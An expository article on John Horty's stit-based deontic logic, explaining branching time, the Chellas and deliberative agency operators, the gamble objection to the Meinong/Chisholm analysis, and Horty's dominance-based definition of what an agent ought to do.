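# Defining what an agent ought to do by its optimal choices: Horty's stit semantics for "ought" and its use for artificial agents

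## Background: choice among possible futures

Deontic logic is the branch of symbolic logic that deals with reasoning about obligation, permission and prohibition. Much of the field has concerned what ought to be the case, which is different from what a particular agent ought to do. The philosopher John Horty proposed a definition of the latter in *Agency and obligation* (1996) and later expanded it into a book, *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001). On his definition, an agent ought to see to it that A, where A is any statement, if every optimal action open to the agent guarantees A. An action is optimal if no other available action dominates it. One action dominates another, roughly, if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do, and better in at least one case.

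*Session 10*, a set of course notes from Ruhr University Bochum, illustrates the definition with a student who can either study for an exam or slack off. At the same time, an administrator picks a hard or an easy examiner. The student may be worse off studying and facing the hard examiner than slacking off and facing the easy one. But whichever examiner the administrator picks, the student does better by having studied. Studying is therefore the only optimal action, and the student ought to see to it that they study. If the hard examiner sometimes fails even students who have studied, however, studying does not guarantee a pass, and the definition yields no obligation for the student to see to it that they pass.

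All of this requires a language that can describe agents and distinguish what an agent's action guarantees from what it leaves to others or to chance. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, argues that a theory of obligation needs such a language. In his view, "ought", in the sense that applies to agents, must govern a statement that some agent does something, even when the grammar of the sentence hides this. His test is whether the statement can be paraphrased as "the agent sees to it that ...". Logicians shorten "sees to it that" to "stit", and the logics built around the phrase are called stit logics.

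In *Algorithmic Ethics*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021) use Horty's logic to state the obligations of self-driving cars. They distinguish four claims about a car: that it *will* change lanes, perhaps because it hits a slippery patch; that it *can* change lanes, though it may never do so; that it *sees to it that* it changes lanes; and that it *ought* to change lanes, though it might fail to. No two of these claims are equivalent, and a logic of what agents ought to do must be able to express all four.

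### The tree of moments

The model represents time as a branching structure with an open future. Saul Kripke suggested this representation in a 1958 letter to the logician Arthur Prior, who developed it during the 1960s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) defines the structure as a set of moments with an "earlier than" relation. No moment is earlier than itself, and if one moment is earlier than a second, which is earlier than a third, then the first is earlier than the third. For any two moments, some moment is comparable with both, which keeps the structure connected. It is a tree because backward branching is ruled out. If two different moments both precede a third, one of the two precedes the other, so paths can split towards the future but never merge.

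This last condition holds for events but not for knowledge. A detective may be unable to tell which of two incompatible sequences of events led to the scene in front of her, but only one of them did, and the tree contains only that one below the present moment.

A moment is a slice of the whole world at an instant. Belnap and his co-authors Michael Perloff and Ming Xu conceded that this idea is Newtonian and at odds with relativity, but defended it as a worthwhile approximation. A history is a maximal path through the tree, meaning a set of moments in which any two are comparable and to which no other moment can be added without losing that property. H(m) is the set of histories that pass through moment m. These histories share every moment up to m and may diverge afterwards.

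Suppose someone says at dusk, "there will be a storm before midnight". Some histories through that moment contain such a storm and others do not, so the moment alone does not determine whether the sentence is true. Stit theorists solve this problem by adopting an idea from Richmond Thomason's 1970 work: they evaluate every sentence at a pair m/h, where m is a moment and h is a history through it. "It will be the case that A" is true at m/h if A is true at some later moment on h.

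A statement is settled at m if it is true at m on every history that passes through m:

□A is true at m/h if and only if A is true at m/h′ for every h′ in H(m).

Its dual, ◇A, is true if A holds on at least one history through m. What is possible in this sense depends on the moment. At dusk, both the storm and its absence are possible. By midnight one of them is settled, and it stays settled because the past always is.

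### Actions as sets of histories

For each agent α and moment m, a function Choice(α, m) divides the histories in H(m) into non-overlapping groups that together include all of them. Each group is an action open to α at m, also called a choice or choice cell in the literature. An action is therefore the set of futures that remain possible when the agent performs it, and this set rarely contains only one. The model does not separately name or describe actions, or represent what the agent intends. This keeps it simple but also makes it coarse, because two things we would describe quite differently count as the same action if they leave the same futures open.

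If an agent has only one action available at a moment m, that action contains every history in H(m), and the agent has nothing to choose between. Belnap suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and that we certainly are when asleep.

These partitions must satisfy two constraints. The first, called no choice between undivided histories, requires that two histories belong to the same action at m if they are undivided there, which means that they share some moment later than m. For example, if a history with a wedding in June and one with a quarrel in June do not divide until May, nobody can choose between them in April.

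The other constraint is the independence of agents. For any combination of available actions, one for each agent, at least one history must lie in all of them. Belnap calls this the "Something Happens" condition. It implies that no agent's action at a moment can rule out an action available to another agent at that same moment. For example, if two passengers are heading for the last free seat on a train, "lunging for the seat" can be available to both at the same moment, but "sitting down in the seat" cannot, because no history contains both of them doing so.

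Horty's dominance test relies on independence, which is an idealisation. The test varies the agent's action while holding the others' actions fixed, which makes sense only if the agent's choice does not affect what the others do. In *Where Responsibility Takes You*, Canavotto (2020) notes that stit logic runs into difficulties when agents do not act independently. She still values it because better-known logics from computer science model what interacting agents can do but capture little of what they actually do.

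### Seeing to it

Stit logicians have more than one operator for "the agent sees to it that A". Belnap and Perloff's earliest operator applies when a choice the agent made earlier guaranteed that A would hold now. The two operators that matter for Horty's definition concern the agent's present action. The simpler is the Chellas operator, cstit, named after Brian Chellas, who in 1969 gave what Belnap takes to be the first explicit semantics for a logic of agency.

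[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the action that contains h.

In words, the action α performs on history h guarantees A, because A holds however things turn out from there. The deliberative operator, dstit, which Franz von Kutschera had already described in 1986 and which Horty and Belnap studied in *The deliberative stit* (1995), adds a negative condition:

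[α dstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if [α cstit: A] is true at m/h and A is not settled at m.

A small tree shows the difference. At dusk (moment m), agent α can shut the front door or leave it open. Four histories pass through m. On h₁ and h₂, α shuts the door and it stays shut; there is a storm on h₁ but not on h₂. On h₃ and h₄, α leaves the door open. A storm blows it shut before midnight on h₃, but there is no storm on h₄ and it stays open. The two actions are therefore {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}. Let D be "the door is shut at midnight", S "there is a storm before midnight", and T "the house has a door".

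| Evaluated at m | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | true | true | true | false |
| S | true | false | true | false |
| T | true | true | true | true |
| [α cstit: D] | true | true | false | false |
| [α dstit: D] | true | true | false | false |
| [α cstit: S] | false | false | false | false |
| [α dstit: S] | false | false | false | false |
| [α cstit: T] | true | true | true | true |
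| [α dstit: T] | false | false | false | false |

The operators agree about D. On h₃ the door ends up shut, but α did not see to it, since the same action could have led to h₄. The operators also agree about the storm, which neither action guarantees. They differ only over T. The house has a door whatever α does, so every action guarantees it, and by the cstit clause α sees to it that the house has a door. By the same clause, α sees to it that every truth of arithmetic holds. The dstit clause excludes such cases.

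*The Logic of Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) defines each operator in terms of the other. Dstit A holds when cstit A holds and A is not settled, and cstit A holds when dstit A holds or A is settled. Horty works mostly with cstit because its logic is simpler. In particular, if an agent sees to it in the cstit sense that A, and A logically implies B, then it also sees to it that B. This fails for dstit. In Belnap's example of why one might want it to fail, a nurse sees to the bandaging of an injured man but does not thereby see to it that anyone is injured.

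Under both operators, an agent sees to something only if its choice guarantees it. Paul McNamara, in a review of Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic*, imagines someone who fires a gun at you and hits you, when a random gust of wind could have knocked the bullet off course but none did. No choice of the gunman's guaranteed the hit, so on either definition he did not see to it that you were hit. McNamara thinks this "smacks of getting away with murder", and the objection looks right if the operators are meant to capture who caused what. Guaranteeing a result is closer to having it under one's control at the moment of choice. Whether a theory of obligation needs that notion is a harder question. It matters because an agent whose obligations extend only to what its actions guarantee will have rather few of them when chance can affect the results.

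McNamara's other objection applies only to dstit. John Locke described a man who gladly stays in a room, unaware that someone has locked the door. Because his staying is settled, the dstit clause implies that he does not see to it that he stays. Anyone who thinks a person can act freely without a real alternative will reject that conclusion.

### Ability and refraining

With an agency operator and a possibility operator in hand, ability needs no new machinery. An agent is able to see to it that A if it is possible that it does so:

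◇[α cstit: A].

At moment m, α is able to see to it that A exactly when at least one action open to α guarantees A. This requires more than A being possible. In the example, a storm is possible at dusk, but α cannot see to it that there is one. An agent may also be able to guarantee A but not its negation. α can guarantee that the door is shut at midnight, since nothing in the example would reopen it, but cannot guarantee that it is open, since a storm may shut it.

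Refraining takes a little more care. You did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, and yet there was nothing you did that amounted to holding back from it. Belnap uses a case of this sort to separate not seeing to something from seeing to it that one does not. Refraining from A is the latter:

[α dstit: (¬[α dstit: A])].

On h₃ and h₄ the agent refrains from seeing to it that the door is shut, although on h₃ the door is shut anyway. Its action guarantees that it does not see to this, and the matter was not already settled, since it could have shut the door. The agent does not refrain from seeing to it that there is a storm, because it was settled at dusk that it would not see to one. It follows from the clauses that an agent refrains from A exactly when it does not see to it that A but was able to in the deliberative sense, so a sleeping agent does not refrain from anything.

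With cstit in place of dstit, refraining from something would be the same as merely not doing it. Whenever an agent does not see to something in the Chellas sense, its action guarantees that it does not, so even people who cannot raise a storm would count as refraining from raising one.

### Standard deontic logic

The system that deontic logicians use as their benchmark, standard deontic logic or SDL, has none of these resources. It adds a single operator to ordinary propositional logic, OA, read "it ought to be that A" or "it is obligatory that A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives these axioms and rules:

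- Every tautology of propositional logic is an axiom.
- O(A → B) → (OA → OB). If a conditional ought to hold and its antecedent ought to hold, then so ought its consequent.
- OA → ¬O¬A. If something ought to be, its opposite is not also something that ought to be.
- From A and A → B, infer B.
- If A is a theorem, so is OA.

A is permissible if ¬O¬A and forbidden if O¬A. Each possible world w has a nonempty set of acceptable worlds, those in which nobody violates any obligation that holds at w. OA is true at w if A is true at every world in this set.

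O therefore behaves like necessity, except that it lacks the axiom OA → A. Whatever is necessary is true, but people sometimes neglect their obligations, so what ought to be the case may not be. Ernst Mally published the first formal system of this kind in 1926, but it turned out to imply that whatever ought to be the case is the case.

The axioms imply that if something ought to be, then so should anything that follows logically from it. If A → B is a theorem, then so is O(A → B) by the last rule, and then OA → OB by the second axiom. So if it ought to be that an injured man is bandaged, SDL implies that it ought to be that there is an injured man. This is one of several well-known paradoxes that deontic logicians have worked on extensively.

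The more serious problem for present purposes is that SDL cannot express some obligations. Suppose Jane is a stranger to your family. Whether your child is punished is none of her business, so she has two obligations: not to bring it about that the child is punished, and not to bring it about that the child goes unpunished. Let C be "the child is punished", and read O as "Jane is obligated to bring it about that". Then ¬OC and ¬O¬C mean only that she has no duty to bring about either result. That is also true of a parent who is free to decide the matter, and such a parent has neither of Jane's obligations. Moving the negations inside gives O¬C and O¬¬C, which contradict each other by the third axiom, even though Jane's two obligations are compatible.

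The missing "not" should apply to Jane's action, which sits between the obligation and the result, but SDL has no separate term for that action. A stit operator supplies one, so we can write O¬[Jane dstit: C] and O¬[Jane dstit: ¬C], and Jane satisfies both by seeing to neither C nor ¬C. The O in these formulas is still SDL's operator on states of affairs, and Jane appears only in the statement it applies to.

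## Up to 1996: ought-to-do treated as ought-to-be, and the gamble that refuted it

Writing Jane's obligations with an O in front of a stit formula presupposes that an agent ought to do something just in case it ought to be that the agent does it. Horty called this view the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, after Alexius Meinong, who gave a version of it in 1917, and Roderick Chisholm, who took it up in 1964.

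Most deontic logicians after Georg Henrik von Wright, whose 1951 paper started the modern subject, assumed in some form that what an agent ought to do can be analyzed in terms of what ought to be. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, gives two reasons. Logicians had a clear semantics for "it ought to be that" and could reuse it, and "Arthur ought to visit his mother" seems equivalent to "it ought to be that Arthur visits his mother".

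With an agency operator, the analysis becomes exact:

α ought to see to it that A if and only if O[α cstit: A].

This form separates claims that English often does not distinguish. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane can choose whether to light a candle. Let L be "the candle is lit". O¬[Jane cstit: L] means that Jane ought not to light it, though somebody else may. O[Jane cstit: ¬L] is stronger. It means that Jane ought to make sure nobody lights it, perhaps by locking it in a box.

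Horty and Belnap's 1995 paper, *The deliberative stit*, dealt with obligation alongside action, omission and ability. Its operator suits the analysis better than Belnap and Perloff's earlier one, which concerns a choice already made, when it is too late for an obligation to affect it. With the deliberative operator, different histories through the moment contain different choices, and some may be better than others.

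### The best histories

To use O in branching time, one has to say which histories play the part of SDL's acceptable worlds. One option is simply to single out, at each moment, a nonempty set of histories that meet whatever standard is in question. Horty instead gives every history a number, its value, which stays the same from moment to moment. The acceptable histories are then the best ones still available:

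OA is true at m/h if and only if A is true at m/h′ for every history h′ with the highest value in H(m).

(If values rise without limit, there are no best histories. OA is then true if there is some history such that A holds on it and on every history at least as good.)

The Ruhr University Bochum notes use an example of Horty's to show the advantage of assigning numbers to histories. Anne ought to fly to her aunt, and if she does not go, she ought to phone. At the first moment, the best history is one in which she flies. Once she has stayed at home, no history through the new moment includes the flight, and the best one left is one in which she phones. The same numbers give the right result at both moments, whereas a simple division of histories into ideal and non-ideal would have to be redone after she stayed at home.

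O defined in this way obeys all the principles of SDL, and two more that connect it with what is settled and what is possible:

- □A → OA. If A holds on every history through m, it holds on the best ones.
- OA → ◇A. The best histories are among those still open, so whatever ought to be is still possible.

McNamara, in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, rejects the second principle. It is now settled that some children will die of starvation, yet this ought not to be the case. The first principle is worse, because it implies that these deaths ought to occur. McNamara also thinks a utilitarian can consistently hold that we ought to cause Jones pain to spare him greater pain, although it ought to be that nobody suffers. These examples suggest that O is narrower than the English phrase and closer to "in the best of the futures still open".

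Putting [α cstit: A] under this O gives an operator that again satisfies SDL. For instance, if α's action on every best history guarantees both A → B and A, it also guarantees B. Replacing cstit with dstit breaks the pattern, because nobody sees to a tautology in the deliberative sense, and so the rule that every theorem ought to hold fails. The analysis also implies that an agent ought to see to something only if it is able to:

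O[α cstit: A] → ◇[α cstit: A].

Since whatever an agent sees to is true, O[α cstit: A] implies OA. The converse does not hold, and Horty uses this to answer the worry that the analysis confuses two meanings of "ought". "Albert ought to win the medal" may mean that Albert deserves it after all his training, or that he had better go and win it for his team. In the model in the Bochum notes, Albert can do his best, which leads to a value of 8 if he wins and 5 if he does not, or he can coast, for a value of 2. It ought to be that Albert wins, because he wins on the best history. But it is false that it ought to be that he sees to it that he wins, because even his best effort does not guarantee a win. It does follow that he ought to see to it that he does his best, which seems right.

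### Fred and Ginger

Peter Geach raised a harder objection in 1982. Necessarily, Fred dances with Ginger if and only if Ginger dances with Fred. Since the two statements hold on exactly the same histories, it ought to be that Fred dances with Ginger if and only if it ought to be that Ginger dances with Fred. By the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, Fred ought to dance with Ginger if and only if Ginger ought to dance with Fred. But Fred may have promised Ginger's mother that he would dance with her daughter, while Ginger has promised nobody anything. In that case Fred ought to dance with Ginger, though Ginger has no such obligation to dance with Fred.

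Horty answers that Geach's argument leaves out agency. Let P be "Fred and Ginger dance together". Geach's necessary equivalence holds between two ways of saying P, but it does not make [Fred cstit: P] equivalent to [Ginger cstit: P], so O[Fred cstit: P] can be true while O[Ginger cstit: P] is false. This happens in a model where Fred has one action that guarantees the dance and one that rules it out, Ginger has only one action, and the histories with the dance are the best. On those histories Fred sees to it that they dance. Ginger does not, because her one action contains every history, including those on which they do not dance.

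This answers Geach's inference, but it treats the dance as something Fred can guarantee, when he needs Ginger's cooperation and ordinarily she could decline. McNamara asks how Fred can then see to it that they dance, and points out that in the model Horty uses, neither partner can see to it that they do not. Ginger's inability, at least, is unavoidable. Suppose Fred had an action that guaranteed the dance and Ginger had one that guaranteed there would be none. By the independence of agents, some history would lie in both actions, and on that history they would dance and also not dance, which is impossible. So whenever Fred ought, on this analysis, to see to it that they dance, Ginger is unable to prevent it.

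McNamara thinks that one person, simply by asking, can bring it about that two people dance. A stit theorist could reply that Fred ought to see to it only that he asks, or that he is willing. That is a sensible duty, but it is not the one in Geach's sentence.

Another way to block the inference is to attach the "ought" to a person. Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad proposed in 1996 to read O as "it ought to be, for Fred, that ...". This is a different operator from "it ought to be, for Ginger, that ...", so nothing about what ought to be for Ginger follows from what ought to be for Fred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as arguably a more plausible way to build an agent's obligations out of simpler parts. McNamara has defended a related view, on which the basic obligation is to be a certain way, such as being at home at noon as promised. An obligation to do something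 is then an obligation to be such that one does it.

### The gamble

Horty himself rejected the Meinong/Chisholm analysis because of an example about a bet. An agent, α, has 5 dollars, which she can keep or stake. If she stakes them, she ends up with 10 dollars if she wins and nothing if she loses. Money is the only thing of value in the example, and she has no control over whether she wins. McNamara refers readers to a passage in Fred Feldman's *Doing the Best We Can* (1986) for comparison.

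Let G be "α gambles" and W be "α wins the bet". The agent α gambles in histories h₁ and h₂ and keeps her money in h₃ and h₄, so her two actions are {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄}.

| Evaluated at m | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| G | true | true | false | false |
| W | true | false | false | false |
| [α cstit: G] | true | true | false | false |
| [α cstit: W] | false | false | false | false |

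The analysis now leads to an obligation to gamble:

1. The highest value of any history through m is 10, and only h₁ has it.
2. So, for any A, OA is true at m exactly when A is true at m/h₁.
3. α's action on h₁ is {h₁, h₂}, and G is true on both of these histories. So [α cstit: G] is true at m/h₁.
4. From steps 2 and 3, O[α cstit: G] is true at m.
5. By the Meinong/Chisholm analysis, α ought to see to it that she gambles.

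Most people would say she has no such obligation. Using dstit would not help. α could have kept her money, so G is not settled, and [α dstit: G] is true at m/h₁ as well.

None of these steps involves the odds. If α's chance of winning were one in a million, h₁ would still be the best history through m and she would still have to gamble. Bartha calls this "doubly strange". The size of the possible loss makes no difference either. In the Bochum notes' version, losing is worth −20 and not gambling is worth 5, and she still ought to gamble. By this reasoning, someone who cared only about money ought to buy any lottery ticket whose prize exceeds its price.

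The Ruhr University Bochum notes list some further consequences. It ought to be that α wins. It also ought to be that she does not see to it that she wins, and even that she sees to it that she does not see to it that she wins:

O[α cstit: ¬[α cstit: W]].

The real problem is the obligation to gamble. The last formula sounds like advice to lose the bet on purpose, but it holds for a harmless reason. Neither action guarantees a win, so it is settled that α does not see to one, and in the Chellas sense every agent sees to whatever is settled. The formula is false if dstit replaces cstit.

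Albert's case helps show where the analysis goes wrong. He too had an action with a good and a less good result, and the analysis handled his case sensibly. But trying and failing was still better for Albert than coasting, so it did no harm to consider only the history on which he won. For α, losing is worse than keeping her money, and Step 2 ignores h₂ even though she cannot perform the action that contains h₁ without risking h₂. Horty's own definition compares actions as wholes, and under it α has no obligation either to gamble or to keep her money.

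Attaching the "ought" to a person does not solve the problem by itself, because the five steps remain valid if what ought to be for α is still whatever holds on the best histories.

The same problem arises when the risk comes entirely from another agent's decision rather than from luck. Bentzen (2009), in *Stit, Iit, and Deontic Logic for Action Types*, describes two friends who cannot communicate and must each decide whether to go into town to meet the other. The value is 3 if both go, 2 if both stay at home, and 1 if only one goes. On the best history both go, so it ought to be that the first friend sees to it that he goes. But he cannot know that the second will turn up, and if the second stays at home, going is the worse choice.

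The intuition is weaker here than in the gamble, because many people would feel that both friends should go. Bentzen grants that friends who reasoned as a group might come closer to that conclusion.

### Objections to the example

Bartha objects that the value of a history is supposed to measure how good it is overall, and α's winnings are somebody else's loss. Suppose a bookmaker stakes 5 dollars against hers. The two of them then have 10 dollars between them on every history, since the winner ends up with all 10 if she bets and each keeps 5 if she doesn't. If a small sum is worth the same to each of them, all four histories are equally good, and therefore all best. Since α does not gamble on h₃, it no longer follows that she ought to gamble. Bartha also suggests a repaired example, in which the choice is between banning and allowing a line of research that could bring cheap energy to everybody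 or end in nuclear disaster. With values of 10 for cheap energy, 0 for disaster and 5 for a ban, the five steps imply that one ought to allow the research, and nobody has opposite gains and losses that would make the histories equally good.

This repair does not answer McNamara, whose objection concerns the logic of "ought to be". Why accept that it ought to be that α gambles? Because it ought to be that she wins, and she cannot win without gambling. This reasoning relies on a general principle, often called inheritance:

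If OA and □(A → B), then OB.

Many deontic logicians doubt the inheritance principle, which says that whatever is necessary for something that ought to be also ought to be. One reason is that if an injured man ought to be bandaged, the principle implies that he ought to be injured. Another is a paradox that Alf Ross published in 1941. If it ought to be that someone posts a letter, the principle implies that it ought to be that they post it or burn it, and they could satisfy this second requirement by burning it. Some logicians defend the principle and explain the paradoxes in other ways, but Frank Jackson and Lou Goble have both developed deontic logics without it. McNamara finds it unfortunate that Horty does not discuss the principle, because the gamble refutes the Meinong/Chisholm analysis only if the principle holds.

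But inheritance follows from the truth conditions for O, so it isn't a separate premise in the five steps above. If A holds on all the best histories, and B holds wherever A does, then B holds on them too. A critic who rejects inheritance therefore has to reject step 2 and define O differently. So the gamble refutes the combination of two claims, that ought-to-do reduces to ought-to-be and that what ought to be is what holds on all the best histories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Horty's target as "one specific form" of the reduction, and cites Jan Broersen and Leendert van der Torre (2003) on whether his argument applies to other semantics for O.

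It also cites Sven Danielsson (2002) for the point that very similar problems arise where nobody acts. Suppose a river may flood. A flood would either enrich the fields (10) or destroy the village (0), while without a flood the harvest would be ordinary (5). On Horty's clause for O, it ought to be that the river floods. If that is as hard to accept as α's obligation to gamble, the problem seems to lie in O and perhaps not in the reduction.

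Both results are acceptable if O means only "in the best of the futures still open". In the best future the river floods and does no damage, and in the best future α gambles and wins. Neither statement is a recommendation, but "α ought to gamble" is, so on this reading the Meinong/Chisholm analysis is false. Keeping the analysis requires a more cautious O, one that counts the possible bad outcomes of a flood or a bet against it. That would build into "ought to be" much the same comparison that Horty makes between actions.

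## 1996 to 2001: ought defined by optimal actions

An agent chooses an action, not a single history, and most actions contain several histories, some better than others. Finding her best action therefore requires defining when one set of histories is better than another. Pigozzi and van der Torre (2017), in *Multiagent Deontic Logic and its Challenges from a Normative Systems Perspective*, describe this step as lifting an ordering of histories to an ordering of actions. Horty took this step in his 1996 paper. In the fourth chapter of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, he defines an ordering of sets of histories, then an ordering of actions, then the optimal actions, and finally a new operator for "ought".

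The values are the same as before, and Horty gives each history a single value for all agents, as a utilitarian would. Bartha, in his review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, would let the values differ between agents and leave some histories unranked relative to each other. The logic could then also cover theories that base morality on agreements between people with different interests.

### Comparing sets of histories

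Let X and Y be sets of histories through a moment m. Y is at least as good as X, written X ≤ Y, if each history in Y is at least as good as each history in X:

X ≤ Y if and only if Value(h) ≤ Value(h′) for every h in X and every h′ in Y.

Y is better than X, written X < Y, if X ≤ Y but not Y ≤ X.

This comparison is demanding, because the worst history in Y must be at least as good as the best in X. If we write each set as the values of its histories, {5, 3} is better than {3, 1}, but neither {5, 2} nor {4, 1} is at least as good as the other. Someone who picks the better set under Horty's ordering is therefore certain to do at least as well as she could have done with the other. Easier tests bring in an attitude to risk. Comparing sets by their best histories would restore the duty to gamble, since 10 dollars is more than 5, while comparing them by their worst histories would create a duty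 not to gamble.

McNamara noticed the odd consequence that the set {1, 0} is not at least as good as itself, because that would require 1 ≤ 0. A set or an action is at least as good as itself only if all its histories have the same value. He asked whether the openness of the future should imply that some actions are not as good as themselves.

That a set can fail to be as good as itself makes little formal difference. Which actions are optimal depends only on which actions are better than others, and no action should be better than itself anyway. Stipulating that every set is as good as itself would leave all the obligations unchanged. But the oddity is a sign of a weakness that no stipulation removes. On this ordering, a lottery ticket plus a free dollar, worth 11 or 1, is not better than the same ticket alone, worth 10 or 0, because winning with the ticket alone is better than losing with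 the ticket and the dollar.

### Background states

Sometimes we can compare two actions piece by piece even though they are incomparable as wholes. Suppose a farmer, α, must choose between sowing an old variety of seed (K₁) and a new one (K₂). At the same moment β, who owns a dam upstream, either releases water (S₁) or holds it back (S₂). The value of each history is the harvest in tonnes.

| | S₁: β releases water | S₂: β holds it back |
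|---|---|---|
| K₁: old seed | 4 | 1 |
| K₂: new seed | 5 | 2 |

As plain sets, the two actions are incomparable, because K₁ ≤ K₂ would require 4 ≤ 2 and K₂ ≤ K₁ would require 5 ≤ 4. Yet the farmer has an obvious argument for the new seed, since it yields a tonne more whether β releases the water or holds it back. Decision theorists call this sure-thing reasoning.

Horty builds it into the ordering of actions by means of background states. A background state for α combines one action by each of the other agents, and contains the histories that lie in all of those actions. Here the background states are just β's two actions. If there are no other agents, the only background state is H(m), the set of all histories through the moment. Horty then compares actions within each state:

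K ≼ K′ if and only if K ∩ S ≤ K′ ∩ S for every background state S.

K′ dominates K, written K ≺ K′, if K ≼ K′ but not K′ ≼ K. Horty calls ≼ weak dominance and ≺ strong dominance. In the example, 4 ≤ 5 and 1 ≤ 2, and neither reverse inequality holds, so K₂ dominates K₁.

The independence of agents guarantees that K ∩ S always contains at least one history. If K ∩ S were empty, it would have no histories to compare, so it would trivially count as both at least as good as every other set and no better than any of them.

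Some later authors leave out the background states. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts (full paper with proofs)* (2019) orders actions by comparing all the histories in one with all the histories in the other, and Pigozzi and van der Torre summarise Horty's ordering in the same way. Leaving out the states makes no difference when there is only one agent, as in the gamble, but in the farmer's case it means that neither seed is better.

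### Optimal actions and the new operator

An action is optimal if it is available to the agent and no other available action dominates it. Dominance act utilitarianism is the view that these are the agent's right actions. If the agent has finitely many actions, what she ought to do follows directly:

⊙[α cstit: A] is true at m/h if and only if every optimal action of α at m guarantees A.

Sowing the new seed is the farmer's only optimal action, so she ought to see to it that she sows it. She also ought to see to it that the harvest is at least 2 tonnes, because it is at least that large in both histories in K₂. She has no obligation to see to it that the harvest is 5 tonnes, since that would require β's help.

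An agent often has several optimal actions. The Ruhr University Bochum notes describe two hosts planning a party, each of whom can invite guest A, guest B or nobody. The value is 10 if the hosts invite different guests, 2 if they invite the same one, 1 if only one host invites somebody and 0 if neither does. Whatever the second host does, the first does better by inviting either guest than by inviting nobody. But neither invitation dominates the other, because which is better depends on the second host's choice. The first host therefore ought to see to it that he invites A or B, but he has no obligation to invite A and none to invite B.

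### The gamble again

In the gamble, staking the money leads to a value of 10 or 0, and keeping it leads to 5. Nobody else acts, so there is only one background state.

1. Keeping the money is at least as good as gambling only if 10 ≤ 5, which is false.
2. Gambling is at least as good as keeping the money only if 5 ≤ 0, which is also false.
3. So neither action dominates the other, and both are optimal.
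4. One optimal action guarantees that α gambles and the other that she does not. So it is not the case that she ought to see to it that she gambles, and it is also not the case that she ought to see to it that she does not.

The result is the same if another person decides who wins. There are then two background states, with gambling better in one and worse in the other. The two friends who cannot agree on whether to go into town are in the same position, so neither is obligated to go or to stay at home.

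Here the Meinong/Chisholm analysis produces an obligation that α does not have. It can also miss an obligation that an agent does have. Suppose the farmer's barn holds only 5 tonnes, and with water from the dam either seed would fill it. Without water, the old seed still yields 1 tonne and the new seed 2. The new seed is as good with water and better without it, so it dominates, and the farmer ought to sow it. But the Meinong/Chisholm analysis considers only the best histories, and so ignores the risk of a dry year. There are now two best histories, and she sows the old seed on one of them, so on this analysis it is false that it ought to be that she sees to it that she sows the new seed.

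By Horty's definition α may gamble or refrain, but the odds still make no difference. She has no obligation to gamble even with a 99% chance of winning, and no obligation to refrain even if the chance is one in a million. Pigozzi and van der Torre find this acceptable because the example does not mention any odds. They add that more adventurous agents will prefer to gamble, but that the logic does not deal with such preferences. This is a good defence if nobody knows the odds, but it is weaker when they are known, because a model of this kind cannot represent them.

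### Probability and causal independence

Horty deliberately left out probabilities. According to McNamara, he thought the probabilities of outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when the outcomes depend on what other agents choose. His account is for what decision theorists call "uncertainty", where the agent does not know the relevant probabilities, rather than "risk", where she does. The farmer, for example, may have no idea how likely her neighbour is to release the water, and assigning a probability to a free choice may not even make sense.

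She does not need a probability to choose between the seeds. If the probability that he releases it is p, the old seed yields an average of 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p tonnes, and the new seed 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p. The new seed averages exactly one tonne more for every value of p, so anyone who did have a probability would reach the same conclusion.

But the calculation uses the same p for both seeds. Suppose the neighbour dislikes the new variety, and would release the water with probability 0.9 if the farmer sowed the old seed but only 0.1 if she sowed the new one. The averages are now 3.7 tonnes for the old seed and 2.3 for the new, so sowing the new seed would be a mistake, even though it is still better in both columns of the table.

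The independence of agents, as a condition on the tree, does not exclude this case, because it requires only that each combination of actions be possible, and all four still are. Sure-thing reasoning needs the stronger condition that β would have done the same thing if α had acted differently. Horty assumes this holds for choices made at the same moment, when neither agent can react to the other. If the neighbour instead waits to see what comes up in the field, he chooses at a later moment, and his choice supplies no background states for the farmer's choice now. We then compare {4, 1} and {5, 2} as wholes, and the farmer has no obligation to sow either seed.

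Another of Horty's examples, discussed in the Ruhr University Bochum notes, shows how reasoning by cases can go wrong when the cases depend on the agent's own choice. A student reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it. If he passes, slacking off is worth 6 and studying 4. If he fails, slacking off is worth 2 and studying 0. He concludes that he should slack off. His argument has the same form as the farmer's, but whether he passes depends partly on whether he studies. If his chance of passing is 80% when he studies and 10% when he doesn't, studying has an expected value of 3.2 and slacking off 2.4. Horty's definition does not support the student's argument, because passing and failing are not choices made by another agent. Without those cases, the possible values of studying, {4, 0}, and of slacking off, {6, 2}, are incomparable, so the definition yields no obligation to do either.

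A harder case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. You can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing €1,000. Earlier, a being who predicts such choices with 90% accuracy put €1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Whether or not the closed box contains money, you get €1,000 more by taking both boxes. But people who take only the closed box can expect €900,000 on average, compared with €101,000 for people who take both.

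The notes leave the puzzle open and warn against using sure-thing reasoning where the cases depend, causally or probabilistically, on the choice. Horty's condition concerns only causal dependence. By the time you choose, the money is in the box on every history through that moment or on none, so your choice cannot change that. Taking both boxes is the only optimal action in either situation, so by the definition you ought to take both. Philosophers who favour taking one box think the correlation between choice and prediction should count as well, and they would have to reject this result.

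A more practical limitation is that background states are built only from other agents' choices. If rain replaces the dam in the farmer's example, the new seed is still a tonne better whether it rains or not, but no agent decides the weather, so there is only one background state. That makes {4, 1} and {5, 2} incomparable again, so both actions are optimal and the farmer has no obligation to sow the better seed.

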